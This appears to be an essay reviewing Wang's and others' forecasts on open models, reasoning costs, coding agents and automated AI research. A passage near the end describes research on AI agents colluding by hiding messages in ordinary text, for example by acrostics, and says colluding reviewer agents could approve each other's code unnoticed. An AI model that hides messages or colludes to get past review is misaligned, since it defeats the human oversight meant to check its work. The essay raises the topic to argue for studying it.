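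Fanelli had raised a different worry, that a wealthy backer can pay once to train an open model but cannot keep paying every time someone uses it. This has mattered less than he feared, because other companies run open models and charge users for the computation. By May 2026, AINews was reporting that two such companies, Fireworks and Baseten, had passed valuations of $10 billion.

Even so, open models have not drawn level with closed ones. OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, a month before R1 came out. Similarly, in April 2026 AINews announced that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 had caught up with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February and already replaced with Opus 4.7. "Catch up" was a headline writer's judgement rather than a measurement, but a lag of some months also fits the end of 2026, when the best open-weight models were Chinese and still behind the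 best closed models on sale.

Wang was too relaxed about distillation, a form of copying in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He thought OpenAI could deal with it by banning offenders from its service, and said "It's no big deal". In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models on an industrial scale. The AINews headline put the number of "attacks" at more than 16 million. If the accusation is right, bans were not enough, and open models catch up as quickly as they do partly by training on the outputs of closed ones.

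### Whether reasoning spreads beyond mathematics

Labs train models to reason using problems with checkable answers, so Wang asked whether this skill would carry over to other tasks. His early impression was favourable. He thought people underrated o1 for summarising, following instructions and creative writing, and had used it to write lyrics for the podcast's introductory songs. He also mentioned an OpenAI demonstration in which the model wrote whole paragraphs without the letter A.

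That last example is weaker evidence than it seems. A program can instantly check for a missing letter, and can check most rhymes almost as easily. A model that obeys such rules has learned to satisfy constraints, which is much of what mathematics and coding require. Obeying them doesn't show that the lyrics were good, and Wang cut the songs after some listeners kept skipping them.

In the 2025 interview, Brown gave a stronger example, OpenAI's Deep Research, which spends several minutes searching the web and then writes a report. No formula can score a report as right or wrong, yet people found the reports useful, and Brown called this an existence proof that reasoning models can succeed without easily checked answers. When Fanelli asked whether users could tell a good report from one that only looked good, Brown said his impression was that they could. But Brown works for the company that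 sells the product, and its popularity does not show how often its reports are wrong. The example shows that reasoning can help outside mathematics, but not that models improve as fast there as they do in mathematics.

The best evidence on speed is *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, which examined four measures of progress and found strong signs of acceleration in three: its own index of general capability, an index of mathematics tests, and METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In all three, the best fit was one straight line for ordinary models and a separate line for reasoning models that starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. Epoch AI plotted METR's measure on a logarithmic scale, so the steeper line there means that the time horizon doubles in a half to a third of the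 time.

Those three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks that are harder to check. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that labs have not trained for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models existed, so a change in pace would be hard to detect. Reasoning has spread beyond mathematics and science, as Wang hoped, but the evidence that it has sped up progress still comes mostly from subjects where a computer can check the answers.

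### The price-versus-Elo chart

Wang had been plotting models' prices against their Elo scores since about March 2024. In the review he said that quality that had cost $40 to $50 per million tokens at the start of the year now cost about $0.075. (Wang said "per token", an obvious slip.) That is a 530- to 670-fold drop. He had been telling people that the price of a given level of intelligence fell tenfold a year, and he thought too few people had noticed how much faster it was now falling.

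The chart also seemed to predict prices. In September 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro cost more than other models with similar scores. Google then halved the price, which put the model on the same curve as its competitors. Wang thought this showed that the curve was real, not something "some random person on the internet drew".

His starting price exaggerates the fall. The $40 is roughly GPT-4's launch price of $30 for input and $60 for output, averaged over three input tokens for every output token. But since November 2023 OpenAI had also been selling GPT-4 Turbo, which voters rated higher, for $10 and $30, or $15 on the same average. For a customer who chose Turbo in January 2024, the price still fell by a factor of about 200 in one year.

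Reasoning models cause a different problem, because a customer pays for tokens but wants answers:

$$\text{cost per correct answer} = \frac{\text{price per token} \times \text{tokens per attempt}}{\text{share of attempts that succeed}}$$

OpenAI charged six times as much per output token for o1 as for GPT-4o, and it billed customers for the hidden chain of thought. If o1 generated ten times as many tokens, its answer cost sixty times as much. o1 could still be worth the price for a problem that GPT-4o almost never solved, but not for a routine email.

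Models of similar size can differ even more. The AINews issue that carried *The Inference Inflection* cited a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On the firm's tests, IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, wrote 4 million output tokens, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B wrote 78 million. At the same price per token, Qwen's output would cost almost twenty times as much. Granite also scored lower than its stronger rivals, so the extra tokens may have been worth paying for, but that can't be determined from token prices alone.

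Wang's chart included o1-preview and o1-mini but lacked R1, Alibaba's QwQ, Google's Gemini Flash Thinking and what he called "all the other sort of thinking models", which he intended to add. The steep fall he described therefore applied to models that answer straight away, just as customers were starting to pay for many more tokens per answer.

### Better models or longer thinking

The philosopher Toby Ord made the sceptical case about reasoning models a few weeks later in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). When OpenAI launched o1, it published charts on which accuracy rose in a straight line against computation plotted on a logarithmic scale. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required multiplying the computation, and so the cost, by the same factor. Ord pointed out that repeated attempts at a problem produce much the same line, although he guessed that o1 did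 better than repeated attempts would.

His main example was o3's result on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. OpenAI's o1 had scored up to 32%, and three months later o3 reached 88%. But the high-scoring version of o3 used over a thousand times as much computation as the cheapest version of o1. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would do one for about $3. Ord expected costs to fall about fourfold a year, so it would be roughly five years before a model could match that score at a human price. On this view, OpenAI had demonstrated a level of performance that would become affordable in 2030, rather than made that much progress in three months.

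That forecast was much too slow. In December 2025 ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. The cost had fallen by a factor of more than 250 in a year. Developers also had another year to train on similar puzzles, so costs may have fallen less on unfamiliar work. Even so, the drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning models improve mainly because someone spends more on each answer.

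In October 2025 Ord tried to separate the gains from longer thinking from the gains from reinforcement learning. He read OpenAI's o1 charts as showing that a hundredfold increase in thinking raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At those rates, ten times more reinforcement learning improves the score about as much as three times more thinking. Increasing reinforcement learning was cheap at first because labs started with almost none. Once a lab spends as much on it as on pretraining, as xAI appeared to do for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase makes the total cost of training 5.5 times as large. Ord concluded that labs would soon have to rely on longer thinking, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

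Epoch AI's finding of faster progress does not refute this, because it tracks scores without holding the cost of an answer constant. More thinking, more reinforcement learning and the first visible reasoning all arrived within a few months, so the analysis cannot separate their effects. Ord was probably right that longer thinking produced most of the first gains. But he underestimated how quickly labs would learn to get the same results with less thinking, a trend Brown had told Wang was underappreciated.

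Brown has come to think, as Ord did, that labs should publish the whole curve of a model's performance against computation. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (2026) argues that a single benchmark score hides how much performance depends on computation. Ord had also asked for human performance to be plotted on the same chart.

In 2025, Wang asked Brown what the cause would be if progress from inference-time compute stalled by 2030. Brown named money first and then time. If a model thinks for three weeks, researchers must wait at least three weeks to see whether a change has improved it, and Brown called this perhaps the strongest argument for expecting slow progress. Thinking times have lengthened since. According to the Stanford CS224R slides, o1 worked for seconds and o3 for minutes, and by 2026 programs that call a model repeatedly could keep it working for days or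 weeks. Running many attempts in parallel saves time, but the slides show that the gains are limited. Choosing the most common of its answers raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a mathematics test from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the score stopped improving before 100 attempts.

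## How soon agents will do software work and AI research

At the end of Latent Space's 2024 review, Wang called 2025 "the year of the agent in production", though he had remarked earlier in the episode that everyone was calling 2025 the year of agents, "just like they said last year". Fanelli was less sure, and expected an AI winter if agents failed.

Wang's evidence was mostly about what companies planned to sell. Sutskever had used the word "agentic" on stage, Google had announced a browser agent and a coding agent, and OpenAI was preparing an agent called Operator. Wang thought OpenAI would charge $2,000 for Operator if it could replace a junior employee. OpenAI released it in January 2025 as part of its $200-a-month plan.

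Wang's comments on older products were a better guide. Devin went on general sale, at $500 a month, nine months after its famous launch video. Wang expected a product like Devin to work but wasn't sure it would be Devin. AutoGPT, an open-source agent from 2023, had attracted enormous interest but little use, which Wang blamed on its promise to do anything. He thought that, apart from ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM, the products that succeeded did small things such as completing code or reviewing a proposed change. That reasoning supports a narrower forecast than the one he made, in which agents do coding first and everything else later.

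The narrower forecast came true. In April 2026, Wang told Effron in their Latent Space conversation that 2025 had been the year of *coding* agents, and that in 2026 they would be "breaking containment" to do other work. Even the coding forecast only narrowly came true. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom programmers follow closely, called agents "slop". Two months later, he had completely changed his mind, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin.

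### SWE-bench from 13% to 80%

SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report or feature request from an open-source Python project, and the project's code at the time. The agent edits the code, and the benchmark then runs tests the agent has not seen. Wang said in the 2024 review that the best score rose from 13% at the start of the year to about 50% at the end. Patel's forecast of 80% for the end of 2025 sounded fine to him.

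The first two figures aren't quite comparable. The 13% appears to be Devin's result from March 2024, on a sample of the full benchmark. The 50% fits SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks checked by human engineers, on which the open-source agent OpenHands scored 53%. On the full benchmark, OpenHands solved about 29%. Agents therefore roughly doubled their score between March and December, less than the almost fourfold increase in Wang's figures.

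Claude Opus 4.5 passed Patel's 80% mark on SWE-bench Verified on time, and OpenAI stopped using the test three months later. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI stopped because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The first flaw raises scores and the second lowers them, so it is unclear whether the 80% is too high or too low. Memorisation is unlikely to explain all of the large gain from 2024 to 2025, but the last few points gained before OpenAI dropped the test are very weak evidence of progress.

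### Short code, long AGI

In a 2025 essay on joining Cognition, Wang claimed that AI for software work will take 20% as long to achieve as general AI and capture 80% of its value. Under the heading "Short Code, Long AGI", Wang gave three reasons. Progress is faster in coding than in other fields because a computer can check code. The people who build coding AI also use it, so each improvement helps them make the next. The market for software is far bigger than it looks, because building software costs so much that most of what people would want never gets built.

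The numbers come from the Pareto principle, not from anything above. The principle is a rule of thumb that a fifth of the effort yields four fifths of the result. The essay's forecast also depends heavily on the start date. Suppose coding counts as done at the end of 2026. If the start date is January 2025, coding took two years, so general AI should take ten and arrive at the start of 2035. If the start date is ChatGPT's release in late 2022, general AI should arrive around 2042.

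The first reason has held up well, though it applies to mathematics as well as code, since a computer can check answers there too. In May 2026, Latent Space reported in a headline that an OpenAI model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős for under $1,000.

The second reason weakens the claim in the essay's title. If coding AI speeds up the people who build AI, it should also bring general AI closer, which narrows the gap between "short" and "long". To support the claim, Wang would need to identify an obstacle that better software can't remove, such as a shortage of chips or real-world data.

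Wang has since made the 80% claim hard to disprove. He told Effron that software eats the world and coding agents eat software, so coding agents eat the world. If an agent that prepares a company's accounts counts as a coding agent because it writes scripts, nearly all the value of AI comes from coding by definition. A fairer test would count only what people pay for software development. Wang also had a practical use for the thesis. Turing Post quotes him as saying that gaps in how people told Cognition's story were holding back its recruiting and sales.

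### Whether coding changed in December 2025

The AINews issue of 25 February 2026 opens with an "uneasy feeling that coding has changed forever". Latent Space cited four sources as evidence. Karpathy and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, both described December as a turning point. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said it was now "self-hosting", meaning it writes its own code. SemiAnalysis estimated that Claude Code wrote about 5% of the commits (saved changes) on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code.

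Two of the four work for companies that sell coding agents. Karpathy's testimony is worth more, because he had said the opposite in public so recently and because he described a particular job. He asked an agent to set up a language model on a machine at home. It arranged secure access, downloaded and tested the model, built a server and a web page for it, made the whole thing restart automatically and wrote a report, with very little help from him. It's one job by an expert user. But an agent that finishes a chain of that length has overcome the problem that sank earlier ones, because small errors compound. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one failure ruins the job, a hundred-step job succeeds only 37% of the time:

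$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. A modest gain in reliability can therefore feel like a sudden change, which may be what people noticed in December.

The 5% figure measures the volume of commits, which can be anything from hobby projects to repairs to a bank's payment system. The data were also sparse and had no time series, so they can't show whether the figure jumped in December or climbed steadily. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, Wiblin reviewed a longer list of such evidence, including models that finish software tasks that take a professional a full day. He found it impressive but less decisive than it looks, because models still struggled with complicated real-world work.

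### The last jobs

Ten days after the December essay, Latent Space's *AI Engineer will be the LAST job* (2026) considered how all this would affect employment. In it, Wang admits to being "the most biased person in the world on this" and says the idea began as a joke. Latent Space was responding to the investment firm Citadel, which it quoted as pointing out that job postings for software engineers were rising while postings overall fell, even though models were getting better at software engineering.

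A common explanation is the Jevons paradox. When something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises.

$$\text{engineers employed} = \frac{\text{software produced}}{\text{software produced per engineer}}$$

If AI doubles what each engineer produces, employment grows only if demand for software more than doubles. Wang thought that citing the paradox understated what was happening, and he offered a mechanism. By Anthropic's count, software engineering already made up over half of the uses of Claude, and he saw no reason for the share to stop growing before 80% or 90%. Agents for other office work are coding agents underneath. Anthropic built Cowork, its general office agent, on Claude Code, and the popular personal agent OpenClaw runs on a coding agent called Pi. To teach such an agent a new task, someone writes a short file of instructions. With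 every new file, agents take over another task from another profession, and engineers write the files and keep the agents running.

Wang argued that engineers will keep their jobs longer than the people whose work they automate, until only AI engineers and AI researchers are left. He concluded that the researchers "will probably hang up their hats first", because engineers would still be deploying what the researchers had produced.

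The middle of this argument is good, since coding agents did spread into other work in 2026 much as he described. The last step is much weaker. An AI able to replace the best researchers could presumably also install its own successor at an insurance company, so the engineer's job would have to survive for some other reason, such as customers who insist on a human they can hold responsible. The essay also covers the order in which jobs disappear but has no forecast of how many engineers there will be, and the last profession to go could be very small by then. Job postings are a poor substitute for such a forecast, since the size of a rebound depends on how far they had fallen.

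Louis Knight-Webb (2025), in *AI Killed The AI Engineer*, had argued for the reverse order. AI engineers made their living from tricks that got better results out of weak models, and newer models did most of these natively. Knight-Webb had spent much of the previous six months removing components that his own team had built. Second Thoughts' *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…* adds that engineers staff the AI labs and will automate the work they know best. Wang accepts that coding was automated first, and both arguments explain why. Neither shows that engineers lose their jobs when their tasks are automated, and Knight-Webb was still employed, doing different work.

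By contrast, *Forward Deployed Engineers and the Future of AI Engineering*, a letter from DeepLearning.AI, predicts far more jobs for AI engineers. It points to the engineers whom OpenAI and Anthropic now place inside client companies to adapt agents to each client's needs. This is the "last mile" work Wang had in mind, but DeepLearning.AI sells courses to AI engineers, so it has much the same bias as Wang.

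Three weeks later, Latent Space's *The Last 4 Jobs in Tech* (2026) presented a scheme by the writer Yoni Rechtman for the four roles that will be left in technology companies after AI. In a few sentences of commentary, Wang links the scheme to his own earlier ideas about AI engineers and "tiny teams", and to a comparison by Karri Saarinen, who runs the software company Linear, with the roles players take in World of Warcraft. The scheme is a way of thinking about organisation charts, and Wang draws no testable prediction from it.

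By 28 October Wang was writing as if the matter were settled, asking in the subtitle of Latent Space's *Anthropic ends Coding Interviews* why anyone should code for a job "since coding is solved". He gave no argument for this in the commentary, most of which quotes Felix Rieseberg, a hiring manager at Anthropic who had stopped giving candidates coding tests because Claude was better at them. Rieseberg advised junior engineers to pick an ambitious idea that matters to the business, build a working prototype over a weekend and show it to people.

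An interview problem is short, self-contained and clearly stated, and most paid programming is none of these. The same issue of AINews mentions that Cognition had just released a new version of its coding benchmark, FrontierCode, which it would have little reason to do if coding were solved.

### The work around the code

Even where agents write code very well, a company gains only as much as the rest of its work allows. Suppose writing code takes a share *s* of the time needed to release a piece of software, and AI makes that part *k* times as fast while the rest stays the same:

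$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - s) + s/k}$$

If coding takes 40% of the time and AI triples its speed, releases come about 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would come only about 1.7 times as fast, because people would still need the other 60% of the time to decide what to build, review it and test it. The 40% is only an illustration, but every company has a limit like this and can exceed it only by automating the rest of the work.

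In the April episode, Wang said he expected some companies to try running as "dark factories", where models write the code and ship it with no human review. These companies would have to rethink testing from the beginning. Earlier that month, Latent Space had released an interview with Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI about a project with, according to the title, a million lines of code that no person wrote or reviewed. Wang also gave an example of the delay from his own business, which pays about $200,000 a year for software to manage events and sponsors. He thought he could build a replacement with AI for perhaps $2,000, but he had not done so because he had to persuade his team first. He expected to put it off for a year, though not for five. Wang had called 2025 the year of the agent and still had to persuade his own colleagues, so a claim that coding is solved is weak evidence of how quickly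 other firms will change.

Wang expected agents to spread beyond programming in 2026, but they were still less capable at other work. In March, Latent Space's news digest described a new banking section of Tau Bench, in which an agent must handle customer support using 698 documents. The best models solved only about 25% of the tasks.

Latent Space's February digest had relayed a likely reason. Researchers argued that agents' reliability had improved much less than their capability, and that one small mistake with a tool made the next more likely, so a single slip could ruin a long job. The digest's summaries are second-hand, and newer models have probably done better since. But this unreliability may explain why agents spread first through programming, where tests catch many mistakes before they do harm.

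### Automating AI research

In the 2024 review, Wang said the leading labs cared most about when "researchers can automate their own jobs". He was discussing MLE-bench, OpenAI's test of whether agents can do machine-learning work. He said such automation, if labs ever achieved it, would put a kink in the acceleration curve, but he didn't give a date.

Fifteen months later he thought he could see the beginning of it. Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026) is about a small program that Karpathy released. Natural 20's *Karpathy just built a self improving AI research lab* describes how it works. An agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change only if the model has improved. It then tries another change, and gets through about a hundred experiments in a night.

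According to a summary of *Autoresearch*, Karpathy's agent made about 700 changes to his training code and found about 20 (3%) that helped and whose benefits added up. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That is a reduction of 11%, or about 0.6% per successful change, on code that Karpathy had already tuned himself. A human researcher would find such work very tedious.

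Wang, excited and a little ironic, wrote that every AI summer has a moment when models seem about to improve themselves without limit, leading to "nirvana or doom", and that this might be the last summer. The experiment supports a more modest conclusion. The agent had a single number to improve and got an answer in five minutes, whereas a lab testing an idea on its largest models may wait weeks. Some of the 20 changes may also stop helping at a larger size. Wang was right that anyone with a GPU could now watch one model improve another, but this was the easiest part of research to automate.

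He also wrote that the field was "well on target" for the goal that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had set of building an automated research intern by September 2026. Pachocki defined this as a system that can meaningfully accelerate human researchers and does more than chat or write code. By early September OpenAI had published a report on how its researchers use coding agents, and Willison noted that this way of working took off there in 2026. On a generous reading OpenAI met the target, though the definition is so loose that it would have been hard to miss.

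It is harder to say whether the kink has arrived. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* expects each leading lab's effective workforce to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. Anthropic has said that Claude writes 80% of the company's code. But research has the same limit as software releases, because faster coding helps only to the extent that coding was the bottleneck. Researchers also have to choose which questions to ask and decide what would count as an answer, and Karpathy had done both before his agent started.

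Wang has written much less about the dangers of AI progress than about its speed. At NeurIPS in 2024 he picked out a paper on AI agents colluding by hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. A crude way to do this is to spell out the message with the first letter of each word. Two agents might not even need to agree on a code first, just as two strangers told only to meet in New York might both go to Grand Central Station. By Wang's account, every model up to GPT-3.5 failed completely at one form of this, and GPT-4 could suddenly do it. He thought the subject would matter once people were worried about alignment (whether an AI's goals match its makers' goals), but that it was "not interesting today".

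The sudden jump is a good reason to have disagreed with him at the time. If an ability can appear between one model and the next, researchers who wait until it matters will start late. The conditions for collusion have also arrived since then. By March 2026, OpenAI had released a plug-in that lets its coding agent review the work of Anthropic's. In a dark factory, only other agents check an agent's code, and their review is worthless if the agents can collude unnoticed. That is a reason to study collusion now, though it isn't evidence that any agents have colluded.

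The greatest worry Wang named was that people would misuse AI. In the Latent Space episode of April 2026, he described a dinner at which Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, and the other guests said what concerned them most. Wang chose biosafety, the danger that someone at home could make a virus that kills half of humanity. He called his answer a cliché, but it surprised the rest of the table. Krieger chose computer security, and Wang later realised that Krieger had already known what Claude Mythos could do. Wang thought Anthropic had oversold the model's dangers, but he also thought the company's precautions were weak. He pointed out that the model isn't really private if 40 companies with 10,000 employees each have access. He assumed that some of those 400,000 people were bad actors.

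Jack Clark of Anthropic has connected the two subjects more directly than Wang has. Clark thinks developers may soon build a system smart enough to design its own successor, and that anyone who believes this carries no risk is guilty of "hubris or insanity".
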